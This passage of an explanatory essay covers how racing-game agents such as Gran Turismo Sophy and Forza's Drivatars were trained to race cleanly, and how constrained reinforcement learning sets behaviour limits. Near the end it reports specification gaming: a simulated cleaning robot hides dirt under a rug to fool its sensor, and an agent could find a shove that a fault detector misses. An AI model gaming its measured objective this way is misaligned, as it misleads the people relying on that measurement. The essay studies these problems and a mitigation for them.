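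The team then divided the area around the agent into a grid and reserved a set of network inputs for each cell. If the centre of an opponent's car was inside a cell, that cell's inputs gave the car's relative position, velocity, steering angle and other details. If two cars were in the same cell, the network received only the nearer one's details. A car that moved a few centimetres into the next cell switched to a different set of inputs, which could make the agent's predictions jump. More training might have smoothed out these jumps, but only for the positions that training opponents occupied, so human drivers might still have triggered them.

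The final design used two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each ordered from nearest to farthest. The lists covered cars up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) and 20 metres behind. Each list had seven places because no race would have more than eight cars, and empty places were filled with zeros. The agent could perceive every car close enough to matter, and cars changed places in the lists much less often than they would have crossed between cells.

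Sony AI explains these choices but gives no collision figures for the three designs. It says the lists, larger networks, better learning algorithms and more varied practice made the agent competent enough to drive safely close to other cars.

More information did not always help. The July agents also received a simple signal that a car was within 75 metres ahead, and they relied on it too much. They had rarely met cars 30 to 75 metres ahead in training, and they slowed down for them even though cars that far away posed no danger. The team removed the signal, which added nothing to the lists, and gave the agents more practice at catching distant cars.

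Even the lists reduced each opponent to a single point, without showing which way the car was facing. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is why their camera-based agent won by larger margins than a version of Sophy on the narrow Tokyo Expressway track in Gran Turismo 7. A camera image shows how another car is angled, which helps the agent judge whether it can fit through a gap. At Sarthe, however, the camera-based agent spent more time in contact with other cars than Sophy did, apparently because knowing opponents' exact positions helped Sophy avoid collisions at the crowded first corner. Both agents trained and raced only against the game's built-in drivers, so this comparison doesn't show how either would cope with people.

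### Practising situations that seldom occur

Etiquette matters most in situations that may occur only a few times in a race, such as a crowded start or a pass at the end of a long straight. An agent that drives lap after lap gets little practice in them. Some also depend on how the opponents drive. If the car ahead always keeps right, the agent will learn to pass only on the left.

A retired competitive Gran Turismo driver helped Sony AI choose a few critical situations on each track, and the team started the agent in randomised versions of them. The agent also practised general driving alone and near one, two, three or seven opponents. For some passing exercises, simple control programs kept the opponents on a chosen side of the road. When an agent lost control during a test at Sarthe, the team started further practice from the moment just before the mistake.

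The agent could still forget one skill while practising another, so the team stored experience from different kinds of exercise in separate tables and drew fixed proportions from each whenever it updated the network. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) reports that this made performance much more consistent. The published experiments on this training measure team scores and passing skill, not collisions, so its effect on clean racing is likely but untested.

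### How the team chose a policy

Even after an agent had stopped improving overall, its policy continued to change as training went on. One saved version might be slightly better at slipstream passes, which use the reduced air resistance behind another car, and slightly worse in a chicane. The team had to choose which versions would race people, and it did so in stages:

1. The training system saved policies at regular intervals, which produced thousands of them over the course of the experiments.
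2. Each policy drove a single race against other agents. The team compared lap times with collisions and time off the track and kept the policies that offered the best trade-offs. A policy that was both slower and rougher than another was out, while a slow but very clean one could stay in.
3. The remaining policies went through what Sony AI calls an N-athlon, a series of tests of particular skills such as starting and slipstream passing. A spreadsheet ranked the results.
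4. A committee of researchers studied the rankings, plots and videos and picked a small group that seemed the most competitive and the best behaved.
5. Every pair of policies in this group met in four-against-four races with the scoring system of the exhibition. The committee looked at collisions as well as points and chose the finalists.
6. Test drivers at Polyphony Digital raced against the finalists, and their subjective reports counted towards the final decision.

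The test drivers found faults that had not appeared in races between agents. Some agents moved aside timidly when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance, because no other agent had done this to them. After the July event, the team added tests for unnecessary braking under pressure and for slowing down behind a distant car.

MIT Technology Review's *Sony's racing AI destroyed its human competitors by being nice (and fast)* (2022) reports that throughout the preparations for October, Sony tested the agent against top drivers every week or two and kept adjusting it. Wurman said these tests gave the team the feedback it needed to balance aggression and timidity.

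### A separate policy for the first 2,100 metres

The start at Sarthe was difficult enough to need its own policy. Eight cars accelerated from a standstill and soon reached a chicane. Eight copies of Sophy could get through it fairly smoothly, but whenever human drivers took part, the start became chaotic and the cars bumped each other a fair amount. The team tried many variations of the reward before it found a starting policy that the test drivers accepted and that did not give up too many places. In October, the agents used this policy for the first 2,100 metres and then switched to a slightly more competitive one.

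Even so, the agent that started at the front collided with a human driver in the first chicane, slid off the track and fell to last place, although it recovered to win the race. In a friendly rematch immediately afterwards, the agents used the starter policy throughout, with similar results. One race is weak evidence, but it suggests that the policy chosen for an acceptable start was not much less competitive over a whole race.

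### The results in July and October

The same four Japanese drivers raced against four copies of Sophy in both events, on the same three tracks and in the same cars. The race at Sarthe was held last and counted double.

| | July 2021 | October 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Team score | Humans 86, agents 70 | Agents 104, humans 52 |
| Agents' collision record | Two infractions and one warning in the whole event | Two penalties for excessive contact at Sarthe |
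| Humans' collision record | One infraction in the whole event | One penalty and two warnings at Sarthe |

In July, an agent won each of the first two races. The finishing positions at Sarthe imply that the agents led 40 points to 38 before that race, which they lost 48 to 30. In October, the agents took the top two places in all three races.

Sony AI attributes the July defeat to the agents' slowness behind distant cars, the braking that let Yamanaka through and a spin by one of the agents. At that time, each agent had separate policies for driving alone and in traffic, and the agent that spun had switched between them mid-corner. MIT Technology Review instead names penalties as a key reason, but Sony AI's explanation is more convincing because it comes from the race logs and the agents committed only two collision infractions in three races.

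The penalties do not show that the agents' manners improved between July and October. The agents received as many contact penalties at Sarthe alone in October as they had collision infractions in the whole July event, though the numbers are too small to show that their manners got worse. Better evidence comes from Takuma Miyazono, who raced in both events. He told MIT Technology Review that in July the agents had entered corners so aggressively that they pushed human drivers off the track, and that the humans had to hold back. He said the October agent "leaves just enough space for your car to go through" when two cars go into a corner side by side.

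The July agents pushed people off the track in corners and also gave way on a straight when they should have held their ground. Changing only the size of the collision penalty would probably have reduced one fault and worsened the other. Sony AI instead changed the opponents, the practice situations, the perception of distant cars, the tests and the size of the network, and made small changes to the reward. Because it made all these changes between the two events, comparing the events cannot show how much each change contributed.

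### How much of the etiquette was in the reward?

Selection by people was probably the smaller part of what made Sophy race cleanly. In the experiment with different opponents, the researchers used the last policy from each training run rather than picking the best-behaved one, and the agents trained with the mixture of opponents still did better than the others on both measures. A committee can also choose only from the policies that training produces, so careful selection might not have helped much among the agents trained without the any-collision penalty.

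Selecting a policy also conveys little information. Choosing one from 4,000, for example, provides about as much as answering twelve yes-or-no questions, since each answer can halve the remaining candidates. That might be enough to reject an agent that brakes when someone lunges at it, but not to teach racing etiquette to an agent that has none.

Human judgement also shaped the training. The team rewrote the collision penalties in the week before the July event because Polyphony Digital's drivers had complained. Researchers decided which earlier agents were well behaved enough to serve as opponents, so the behaviour of one generation of agents affected the next. They also decided which skills to test and what counted as timid. Elia Kaufmann, a robotics researcher at the University of Zurich who did not work on Sophy, told MIT Technology Review that the researchers themselves judged what good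 racing etiquette was. He thought it would be interesting to automate that judgement.

Another developer could copy Sophy's reward exactly and still get an agent that shoves other cars or is too timid around them. The reward's weights suited particular opponents, and the formula doesn't include the researchers' judgement of those opponents. Different opponents might well need different weights, and people would have to judge the results again.

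Lee and colleagues replaced the committee with a simple rule. From each of three training runs for a given track, they chose the saved policy with the largest winning margin among those that spent less time in contact with other cars than a human champion did in his worst race. Anyone can apply this rule without watching a race, but it allows an agent to have nearly as much contact in every race as the champion had in his worst. At Sarthe, the agent they chose spent more time in contact overall than the champion did. The rule also measures only how long contact lasts, so a long, harmless rub counts for more than a brief tap that sends someone into a wall.

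## What happens when agents copy the way players drive?

Sony AI needed test drivers and a committee to judge Sophy because nobody could write down what good racing manners are. Imitation learning would avoid the need to define them if players behaved well on the track, because an agent that reproduces their driving should acquire their manners along with their speed. Microsoft's Forza series spent years using Drivatars ("driving avatars"), computer opponents modelled on real players. In 2023 the studio Turn 10 left players' data out of its new game because the data included their bad driving. The opponents the studio trained without that data also rammed people.

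### One player, one console

Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge, England, developed the first Drivatars for Forza Motorsport, which came out on the original Xbox in 2005. Herbrich writes in *Computer Gaming* that the goal was human-like opponents and that the same model controlled all the computer's cars in the Arcade and Career modes.

Slides from Microsoft (2011) show that a Forza computer driver had one part that chose the racing line, the path a car takes through the corners. Another part handled strategy and interaction with other vehicles, and a controller operated the car. For a Drivatar, the software replaced the standard racing-line model with one learned from the player. According to Dexerto's *Forza developers reveal how they make super realistic AI drivers*, the software learned the lines with a Bayesian neural network, which also represents the uncertainty in what it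 has learned.

Instead of replaying a recording of its owner, a Drivatar used possible lines that the software generated for the segments of the track before each race, and it switched between them during the race to vary the driving. The software drove the car through a virtual controller and the game's full physics engine, according to Xbox Wire's *Forza Horizon 2*. Working in segments may also have helped a Drivatar cope with a track its owner had never seen, because a player who brakes late for one tight right-hander will probably brake late for the next.

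The slides show a learned version of the racing line only, not of the part of the system that dealt with other cars, so these early Drivatars had little opportunity to learn manners, good or bad. They also stayed on their owner's console, where bad driving affected only the owner. Dan Greenawalt, Turn 10's creative director, told Engadget in *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) that the original was "more like a Tamagotchi", the electronic pet, in that you trained it and played with it and nobody else could affect it.

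### A profile that enters other people's races

Forza Motorsport 5, released with the Xbox One in 2013, moved the Drivatars to Microsoft's servers. The game built a profile of each connected player and sent it to race on other people's consoles, so one player's habits could now spoil a stranger's race. The profile also earned credits for the player it was based on.

The system also recorded much more than racing lines. In an interview excerpted in Operation Sports' *Forza Motorsport 5 interview game director talks Drivatar customization more*, Greenawalt said that it logged how players set up their passes, where the other cars were and whether the opponents were friends. His example was brake-checking, or hitting the brakes with another car close behind. The software needs no concept of brake-checking to learn it. If 300,000 players out of a million do it, the system learns that people do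 it, and on which tracks, in which cars and in what traffic they tend to. An individual Drivatar brake-checks only if its own player has trained it to.

A Drivatar's possible behaviors therefore came from the whole population of players, and its owner's driving determined which of them it used. This is presumably also how a Drivatar could drive a car its owner had never driven, since many other people had driven that car. At launch, the population was mainly Turn 10's staff and the people they had brought in to race, but Greenawalt expected millions of players to change the game within a month.

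Brake-checking is a strange example to be pleased with, because it can easily cause a crash, and a rule that blames the car behind would penalise the victim. A count of 300,000 shows that the habit is common, but not that anyone enjoys being brake-checked.

Microsoft even advertised some rough driving. Xbox Wire's list of human touches that players would notice includes opponents who "may even use your car to bounce off of in tight turns". For the open-world game Forza Horizon 2, the developers cared more about a player's aggression and willingness to take shortcuts than about precise braking. The Drivatars started finding their own cross-country shortcuts, which the team regarded as a bonus.

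### What the filters could catch

Turn 10 did expect some players to misbehave. ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI* quotes Greenawalt as saying that the system was "not even allowed to record driving backwards, doing donuts on the track". A program can recognise both from the movement of one car, but ramming is much harder to filter out because it involves two cars and a question of blame. Greenawalt said that the team hadn't trained the Drivatars to run into people, and that players who got hit had usually cut in front of the computer's car and then slammed on the brakes. That was no doubt often true, but a steward would want to see video of such a collision before assigning blame.

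By 2020 Greenawalt was describing a harder problem. According to Dexerto's report on his interview with Ars Technica, the flood of data after the move to servers produced "weird inaccuracies" in the driving, and the developers had to find ways to classify and refine the data the system learned from. The players ranged from strict simulation racers to people who wanted to "smash everything up". Ars Technica's *War Stories* (2020) describes races that turned into "demolition derbies" because the computer-controlled drivers kept trying to crash into the player.

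Turn 10 put hand-written rules on top of the learned behaviour. One rule stopped the Drivatars of people who weren't your friends from deliberately hitting your car, however roughly their owners drove. The rule is sensible, but it is no longer imitation. Turn 10 had to define "deliberate", and Sophy's designers found that a definition of that kind can miss many collisions.

The studio also let players choose how aggressive their opponents were, but at first only through the difficulty setting. In Forza Motorsport 5, Engadget's reporter could make opponents more forgiving by selecting the easiest difficulty, which reduced the experience points earned. Higher difficulties brought more points and more aggression, and the hardest Drivatars were good at blocking open lanes. A fast player who wanted a close race with polite opponents had no obvious setting to pick. Later the series had a separate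 "Limit Aggression" switch. Gamer Matters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive Like* traces the need for it to earlier games, which did little to punish cutting corners or knocking others off the track, so players did both and the Drivatars picked up the behavior from them.

Arithmetic made this worse. Suppose that only one player in ten likes to ram people, and that every Drivatar copies its owner perfectly. In a race against 11 Drivatars, the chance of meeting at least one rammer is

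1 − 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.69

If only one player in fifty is a rammer, the chance that a race includes one is still about 20 per cent. Agents that perfectly copy a mostly polite population can therefore spoil a large share of races, because one bad driver is enough to spoil a race.

### "Ripped it all out"

In a July 2023 livestream, Chris Esaki, creative director of the new Forza Motorsport, said that the developers had stopped copying players' driving and "ripped it all out". Gamer Matters quotes him as explaining that if you drive "like a little hooligan" or crash into other cars, that comes through into the game, and "All of a sudden you're now racing with unsafe drivers." According to Wccftech's *Forza Motorsport Features Machine Learning Powered AI That Can Keep Up*, a friend's Drivatar would keep the friend's paintwork and other customisation but none of their driving.

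It isn't clear how much imitation Turn 10 had left to remove. In the previous game, Forza Motorsport 7, the developers had added three driving lines by hand. PC Gamer's *Forget all that 'Car-PG' stuff, the AI is what makes Forza Motorsport* describes that game's computer drivers as following hand-drawn routes, with the throttle and brake either fully on or off. By then, the players' data may have mainly governed how a Drivatar behaved around other drivers, including how aggressive it was. If so, Turn 10 was removing the part that was supposed to give Drivatars their manners.

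The replacement learned from simulation, running thousands of laps for each track layout and type of car. Turn 10 used machine learning to train the controller, which steers, brakes and accelerates, and to generate 19 driving lines for each combination of track, car and weather. Training ended before release, so the opponents would not learn from customers. In a comparison at the Maple Valley track with the same car, the new driver was 13 seconds faster than the hardest opponent in Forza Motorsport 7.

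Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) reports that the developers still took advice from sim racers, professional drivers and their own designers, some of whom race in their spare time, to reach the right "pace and proficiency". The post describes the training in terms of laps and racing lines and mentions no penalty for hitting other cars.

Esaki presented the new opponents as clean as well as fast, and this was a reasonable hope. Nobody had shown them how to ram.

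### Ramming without a human example

The game came out in October 2023, and players soon reported that its AI drivers turned into them, braked in front of them on straights and kept pushing after a collision until the player spun. In the official forum's thread *Gameplay - AI is too aggressing during race and rams players*, one customer complained to the studio that "The AI does things that you explicitly forbid" in its rules of conduct for players. Another said they could not start from the back of the grid without being penalized for contact that the AI cars had caused.

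A thread like this attracts people with a grievance, and it had only 60 votes when the moderators closed it, but Turn 10 accepted the substance of the complaint. Top Gear's *Forza Motorsport developer promises to improve the AI, car progression and penalties* (2024) quotes the studio as saying its top priorities for early 2024 included "addressing overly aggressive AI" and a cleaner run into the first corner. The studio also listed abrupt braking and "following racing lines too strictly" among the faults players had reported.

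Some of the apparent aggression was probably just cars following the racing line. The fastest path through a right-hand corner starts on the left of the track and sweeps across to the inside. If a player is already on the inside, a car that keeps to this path will hit the side of the player's car, which looks like malice to the player. One player in the forum thread wasn't sure whether the cars were too aggressive or simply didn't react "as if you are there".

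Turn 10's later explanation of the causes supports this. According to its Update 20 post, the system often moved to a "dynamic" line in traffic as each Drivatar tried to find its own ideal path. This could lead to collisions, cars running off the track and "things that a professional driver would not do". The Drivatars had learned to be fast on the best line and had trouble when another car kept them off it.

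Turn 10 worked on the problem for at least a year and a half. It improved passing, reduced unnecessary braking and made the cars follow their lines less closely. The forum thread lists the ramming issue as fixed in Update 11, in August 2024. But in April 2025 the studio still aimed to reduce collisions and "awkward mergers" when a car returned to the ideal line. It also wanted opponents to be faster away from that line, defend their position and overtake without leaving the track.

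Update 20, due the following month, introduced what Turn 10 called a multi-line system. The developers trained the drivers on several lines of traffic and let them blend from one line to another, so that a driver with a car alongside had another fast way through the corner. A driver with a good second line has less to gain from turning in on its neighbour, just as a more skilled Sophy had less to gain from a shove. Turn 10 expected better side-by-side racing and collision avoidance, but its announcement gives no collision rates before or after the change.

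Microsoft merged its two Forza studios in September 2026, effectively ending Turn 10 (Harrison-Lord, 2026, *The face of Forza has retired*), so the studio has lost the chance to continue the work.

Turn 10 changed the controller, the racing lines and the source of training at the same time, so nobody can say whether its new drivers rammed people more or less often than the old Drivatars had. The new drivers did show that a learned driver can drive recklessly without having seen anyone else do it. Removing the human data eliminated one source of bad driving, but it also eliminated whatever the better players had taught, such as how to leave room for a car alongside, which the new drivers could not learn from laps against the clock.

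### Who is Bowie Knife99?

Playground Games, the other Forza studio, released the open-world racing game Forza Horizon 6 on 19 May 2026. Within about a week, players were complaining that a Drivatar named Bowie Knife99 kept ramming them. Windows Central collected their complaints in *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME*. Gould's *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised by the plague* describes videos of the Drivatar chasing people through woods and dropping on them from the sky. Some players stopped trying to win and spent their races pushing it into barriers.

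Reports conflict on whether the Drivatar drives like its namesake. 80 Level's *Aggressive NPC Driver Terrorizes Forza Horizon 6 Players* describes it as mimicking a real person. IGN, in a report reposted by Sameteem, asked the account holder for comment and got no answer. Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* reports that many of the game's Drivatars follow real players' driving but adds, without citing a source, that this one "seems to be a Playground Games creation" for filling empty places on the grid. Gould reports only that many Drivatars have names based on players, developers or other well-known accounts, which fits either explanation.

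Playground Games' own publications don't settle whether it still trains Drivatars to imitate players. *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026), posted three days after the release, acknowledges that the Drivatars were sometimes too fast but mentions neither ramming nor how the studio made them. The official questions and answers, Forza Support's *What is Forza Horizon 6?*, mention only that players can choose how many Drivatars to race against, up to 11. An older support page gave more detail. Manteomax's *What's a Drivatar?*, written for an earlier Horizon game, repeats Microsoft's statement that Forza learns from "the driving behavior of actual players". The 2026 publications don't include that statement, which may mean that Playground Games has given up imitation too, or only that nobody thought to include it.

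The videos can't settle it either. Insider Gaming says the game fills its grids with friends' Drivatars first, so a stock driver that takes the remaining places would appear in many people's races. Even if every Drivatar rammed equally often, the one that appeared most would have the most victims, and once its name was famous, people would film it and ignore the others. A later article by Gould, *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, gives some support for this, since it mentions other Drivatars doing the same things. A fair test would count rammings per race for many different names at the same difficulty. If the rates differed consistently between names, each Drivatar would at least have its own way of driving, although Playground Games might have written it by hand.

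Under the rule that Greenawalt described in 2020, strangers' Drivatars could not make deliberate contact, so Bowie Knife99 should not have been able to target anyone. Either Playground Games doesn't use that rule in this game, or the rule doesn't cover these collisions because the game doesn't classify them as deliberate.

The account holder, if there is one, has an interest in whether the Drivatar copies their driving. Microsoft's marketing used to call Drivatars clones, as Ctrl blog's *Forza’s social interactions with your friends’ clones are a bit creepy* noted with some unease. If the Drivatar only uses the account holder's name, that person may have become notorious for driving they never did.

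Playground Games adjusted the Drivatars in June. Its *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) list improvements to "difficulty balancing", and Gould found a correction in the same update to how the Drivatars behave at the start of a race. Gould hoped fewer cars would hit players side-on at the start line but doubted the update would change much after the start.

### What players do and what they want done to them

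Standard imitation learning adjusts a policy to make the recorded actions as likely as possible in the situations where people took them. If a player rammed the car ahead at a certain corner, a good copy should sometimes ram there too. The calculation does not represent the person in the car ahead, and the training data includes what the driver did but not what that person thought of it.

Much of the driving that Forza recorded must have taken place in single-player races, where programs drove the other cars. Shoving a program's car off the road hurts nobody, so people who would never do it to a friend may do it for fun. A Drivatar that copies them then drives against people the way its owner drove against programs. Greenawalt's system did record whether an opponent was a friend, which could have helped, but the difference between a stranger and a program also matters.

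Bowie Knife99's victims, for example, rammed it because it had rammed them, but in a record of their driving, the revenge looks much like the original offence. If Forza Horizon 6 does learn from its players, its Drivatars are now learning from this retaliation to push people into barriers.

Removing all rough driving from the data would not please every player either. PC Gamer's previewer of the 2023 game liked the computer's drivers most when they made mistakes and crashed. Top Gear's writer liked "elbows-out" racing, and Windows Central's hoped that Playground Games would leave Bowie Knife99 exactly as it was. These are journalists, who can enjoy a crash and write about it, but a player whom Gould quotes complained that Bowie Knife99 "always makes me repeat races".

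How much aggression players accept also depends on whose driving is being copied. In the forum thread *Drivatar tech and behavior*, a player complained that a nephew's Drivatar was too polite. The real nephew would ram the player at the first chance, but his Drivatar had "all the sharp edges of the character sanded off". The player would probably have complained about aggressive AI if a stranger's Drivatar had done the ramming. An agent trained only on the nephew's driving could not learn that this player doesn't mind being rammed by him.

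The "Limit Aggression" switch did collect a little of the missing information, because the person who would be hit chose the setting. That single setting applied to every opponent and every kind of contact. Developers can collect more detailed preferences, for instance by having people compare recorded races and say which they prefer, but the agent is then learning from stated preferences instead of from how people drive.

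## Can designers state the behaviour they want instead of tuning penalties?

Developers at Microsoft's studios did not program the Drivatars' cross-country shortcuts, which they welcomed, or the ramming in the 2023 Forza Motorsport, which they tried to fix. Such emergent behaviour is much of the appeal of learned agents, but it also makes them hard to direct. A designer has no obvious way to ask for the shortcuts without the ramming.

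Jacob, Devlin and Hofmann (2020), in *It's Unwieldy and It Takes a Lot of Time*, interviewed 17 people who made agents for commercial games: seven at big-budget studios, four at independent studios and six in industrial research labs. Seven of the 17 stressed the importance of designers' control. One, who designed creatures with reinforcement learning, said that reinforcement learning puts an interface between the designer and the game. This designer would set a goal, train the agent, watch what it did, adjust some numbers and train it again. Each round took days.

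Designers also lacked control over bots built without machine learning. One designer at a big-budget studio worked with behaviour trees (branching sets of hand-written rules) but could do little more than reorder blocks that engineers had written. An engineer who tuned a bot through dozens of linked settings warned that if you change one without the others, "you'll get into dangerous behaviour accidentally very quickly". Still, somebody in those studios could open a block and edit it, which isn't possible with a neural network.

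The creature designer had come to focus less on the agent's details and more on "providing the props", which meant building a world where interesting things are likely to happen. This approach probably suits a wild animal in an open world better than a racing driver, because etiquette is largely about avoiding particular behaviours. Another interviewee had learned this from agents that imitated people. Without guardrails, they could turn toxic, which improved players' feedback briefly but harmed it in the long run.

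The researchers recruited participants through other participants, and the six who worked in labs built demonstrations rather than finished products, so seven in 17 is not an estimate for the whole industry. The complaint is specific enough to work on, and a group that included Ubisoft's research lab, La Forge, soon worked on it.

### Searching for the right penalties

In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2022) measured how hard it is to get good behaviour by tuning penalties. In their test game, Arena, an agent has to reach a green tile. They wanted it to look at a marker 90 per cent of the time, stay out of lava 99 per cent of the time and avoid running out of energy 99 per cent of the time. The reward function gave the agent points for approaching and reaching the tile and subtracted a fixed penalty for every step in which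 it broke a requirement.

They tried seven sizes for each penalty, from 0.1 to 10 times the main reward's scale, and trained one agent for every combination.

| Requirements | Training runs | Agents that met the requirements and did the task well |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | 7 | Many |
| Marker and lava | 49 | 2 |
| Marker, lava and energy | 343 | 0 |

The two pairs of penalties that worked, 0.1 with 2 and 0.25 with 1, would have been hard to guess. A finer grid or longer training might have found more, and an experienced engineer would not search blindly. But the number of combinations grows very fast as weights are added. Gran Turismo Sophy's hand-tuned reward has eight weights, and testing every combination of seven values for each would take more than five million training runs.

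Designers could describe the behaviour they want in ordinary language. Ma and colleagues built their language-model system to work from text alone, and Sony AI gives the example "drive fast while staying on the track and avoiding collisions". This saves the designer from writing the formula, but the description doesn't specify how many collisions are too many, so the software still has to set that threshold through the weights. Roy and colleagues object that agents can exploit the ambiguity of language, and they would rather have the designer state a number.

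### Turning a penalty into a limit

In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets a limit on each kind of unwanted behaviour, and the training software works out how large the penalty has to be. The formal framework, a constrained Markov decision process, adds one or more costs to the usual reward. The task is to find the policy π that

maximises J_R(π) while keeping J_C(π) ≤ d for every cost C

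J_R is the expected long-run reward, J_C is the expected long-run total of a cost, and d is the limit on that cost. A policy that keeps to all the limits is called feasible. To search for the best feasible policy, the software combines everything into one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − Σₖ λₖ (J_Cₖ(π) − dₖ)

Each cost k has a multiplier λₖ, which can't be negative. Training changes the policy to raise L and changes the multipliers to lower it. For the policy, this is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward R − Σₖ λₖCₖ, so a multiplier is simply a penalty weight. The difference is that the weight changes during training:

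λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + η (J_Cₖ − dₖ))

where η sets the size of the adjustment. If the agent exceeds a limit, the penalty rises. If the agent is under the limit, the penalty falls, and training can concentrate on the task.

This leaves the designer to choose d, which may be no easier than choosing a weight. Few people could say what limit to put on the discounted sum of squared closing speeds, for example. Roy and colleagues mention an earlier project that had to train an unconstrained agent first to learn what range of costs to expect. To avoid this, they allow only costs that are 1 if the agent shows some behaviour in a given step and 0 if it doesn't. The average cost is then the proportion of steps in which the agent shows that behaviour. A limit of 0.01 on the lava cost means "in lava at most 1 per cent of the time", and a designer can set it without training an agent first.

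(Strictly, the discounted total is a proportion only after dividing by the sum of the discount factors, and it gives early steps more weight. In practice, the software takes a plain average over recent steps.)

A limit can also require conduct that no fixed penalty reliably produces. Imagine a car that gets one chance to pass on each lap, worth 20 points, with a 5 per cent risk of contact. The break-even penalty is again 400 points, so the car should always try to pass if the penalty is lower and never try if it is higher. But to pass as often as possible while averaging no more than one contact in 50 laps, it should try on 40 per cent of laps, since 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02. Roy and colleagues note that the best policy under constraints may have to choose at random, which is never necessary without them. In a real race, some chances are safer than others and the agent can take only the safer ones,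 so a well-chosen fixed penalty would usually get close to the best policy.

### A contact limit, worked by hand

Suppose a designer of a racing game will accept at most one contact per 50 overtakes. The cost of an overtake is 1 if the cars touch and 0 if they don't, and the limit is d = 0.02. The penalty starts at zero, and the software updates it after every 500 overtakes, with η = 500. The contact counts are invented.

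| Round | Contacts in 500 overtakes | Contact rate | New penalty per contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0.10 | 0 + 500 × (0.10 − 0.02) = 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 0.05 | 40 + 500 × (0.05 − 0.02) = 55 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.01 | 55 + 500 × (0.01 − 0.02) = 50 |

With a pass worth 20 points, the break-even chance of contact falls from 50 per cent after the first round to about 36 per cent after the second. By the third round the agent is more careful than the designer asked for, and the penalty comes down a little. If all goes well, the penalty settles at a value that keeps the contact rate near 2 per cent, and the designer doesn't need to know that value.

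An engineer still has to choose η and how often to update the multipliers. Roy and colleagues found that the penalties overshot when they updated the multipliers very often using large samples that included many steps from older policies. These settings affect how smoothly training runs but don't specify the desired behaviour, so the engineer can choose them without making decisions about etiquette.

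### When the limits crowd out the task

A limit that the agent can't yet meet causes trouble because its multiplier keeps rising. To demonstrate this, Roy and colleagues required an agent never to touch the ground, which was impossible, for 7.5 million steps, and then replaced the limit with a feasible one for 2.5 million more. The multiplier grew so large that training became unstable and performance collapsed. They prevented this by making all the weights add up to 1:

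λₖ = exp(zₖ) / (exp(a₀) + Σⱼ exp(zⱼ))

Training now adjusts the numbers z instead of the multipliers directly. The main reward has its own number, a₀, and its weight, λ₀, is 1 minus the constraints' total weight. With one constraint and both z and a₀ at 0, the constraint and the reward each have a weight of 0.5. If z rises to 3, the constraint's weight rises to about 0.95 and the reward's falls to about 0.05. An urgent constraint can still dominate, but no weight can exceed 1. With this change, training stayed stable in the same test.

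However, the main reward can now end up with almost no weight. When Roy and colleagues imposed five limits at once in Arena, the agent learned to stay within them but failed at the task entirely. Sophy's overpenalised predecessor had failed in a similar way, by parking at the roadside.

Roy and colleagues therefore made success a constraint too, requiring the agent to reach its goal in at least 99 per cent of episodes. This worked, but the agent learned slowly. The success signal only registers arrival, so an agent that hardly ever reaches the goal gets little information from it. The main reward also credits every step in the right direction. In the final version, the weight on the main reward is the larger of λ₀ and the success constraint's multiplier. That multiplier rises as long as the agent reaches the goal too rarely, and once it exceeds λ₀, the weight on the main reward rises with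 it. They call this a bootstrap constraint.

They tested the complete method in Arena and in OpenWorld, a much larger map with multi-storey buildings, mountains, tunnels and 50 pads that throw the agent into the air. These are the limits they set:

| Behaviour | Arena | OpenWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the goal | At least 99% of episodes | At least 80% of episodes |
| Not looking at the marker | At most 10% of the time | At most 10% of the time |
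| Off the ground | At most 40% | At most 40% |
| In lava | At most 1% | At most 0.1% |
| Above the speed limit | At most 1% | No limit |
| Short of energy | At most 1% | At most 1% |

In Arena, the agents learned to do the task while keeping to all five behavioural limits in 10 million steps, and the bootstrap constraint greatly sped up their progress on the task. In OpenWorld, the agent also succeeded within its limits, with training taking up to 50 million steps.

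The comparison with the penalty searches is a little unfair, since each agent in those searches trained for only 3 million steps. But the 343 failed runs together used more than a billion steps, and even if some would have succeeded with more training, the designer would still have had to run them all. A more serious limitation is that both test games are navigation tasks without opponents, where hazards like lava stay still and nobody has to decide who was at fault for a violation.

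Two of the same researchers later extended the method to other kinds of training in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026), which applied yes-or-no costs and target rates to a driving benchmark and to mathematical reasoning by language models. The training algorithm compares several attempts at the same problem and divides the scores by their spread. If the software adds up the reward and the penalties before dividing, changing one multiplier also changes how much the other constraints count. Standardising each part before adding them made training more stable and the agents better at keeping to their limits. Designers who state a limit don't see this arithmetic, but a mistake in it can make the software enforce something other than the limit they stated.

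### What a contact rate leaves out

The limits in Arena apply to things the game already records, such as whether the agent is standing in lava. A limit on the collisions a racing agent causes would need a reliable fault detector, which Sophy's designers never managed to write.

A limit could make such a loophole worse. If an agent discovers a kind of shove that the detector misses, the measured rate of offences falls. The multiplier then falls too, which reduces the penalty for the offences the detector does catch, whereas a fixed penalty would stay the same.

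Counting every contact brings back the problem of collisions that opponents cause. If opponents cause collisions on 5 per cent of passes, no agent that overtakes can keep to a limit of 2 per cent, and the penalty will keep rising until the agent stops trying to pass. An engineer who watches the multipliers can at least see from the constant rise that the limit may be impossible to meet.

Osei (2026), in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, shows on a very small scale what a good detector makes possible. In a grid of 25 squares, a simulated robot can carry dirt to a bin or hide it under a rug, and a cheap sensor registers both as clean. Trained on the sensor's score alone, the robot delivered no dirt at all. Osei then added a cost of 1 for each piece of dirt that the robot covered or was still carrying at the end. For any policy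 in this little world,

sensor score gained = dirt delivered + cost

so the cost measures exactly how far the sensor is wrong. If something stops the robot after K offences, the dirt delivered can't fall more than K short of the sensor's score in any episode. This is stronger than a limit on the average, which allows some very bad episodes as long as others are clean.

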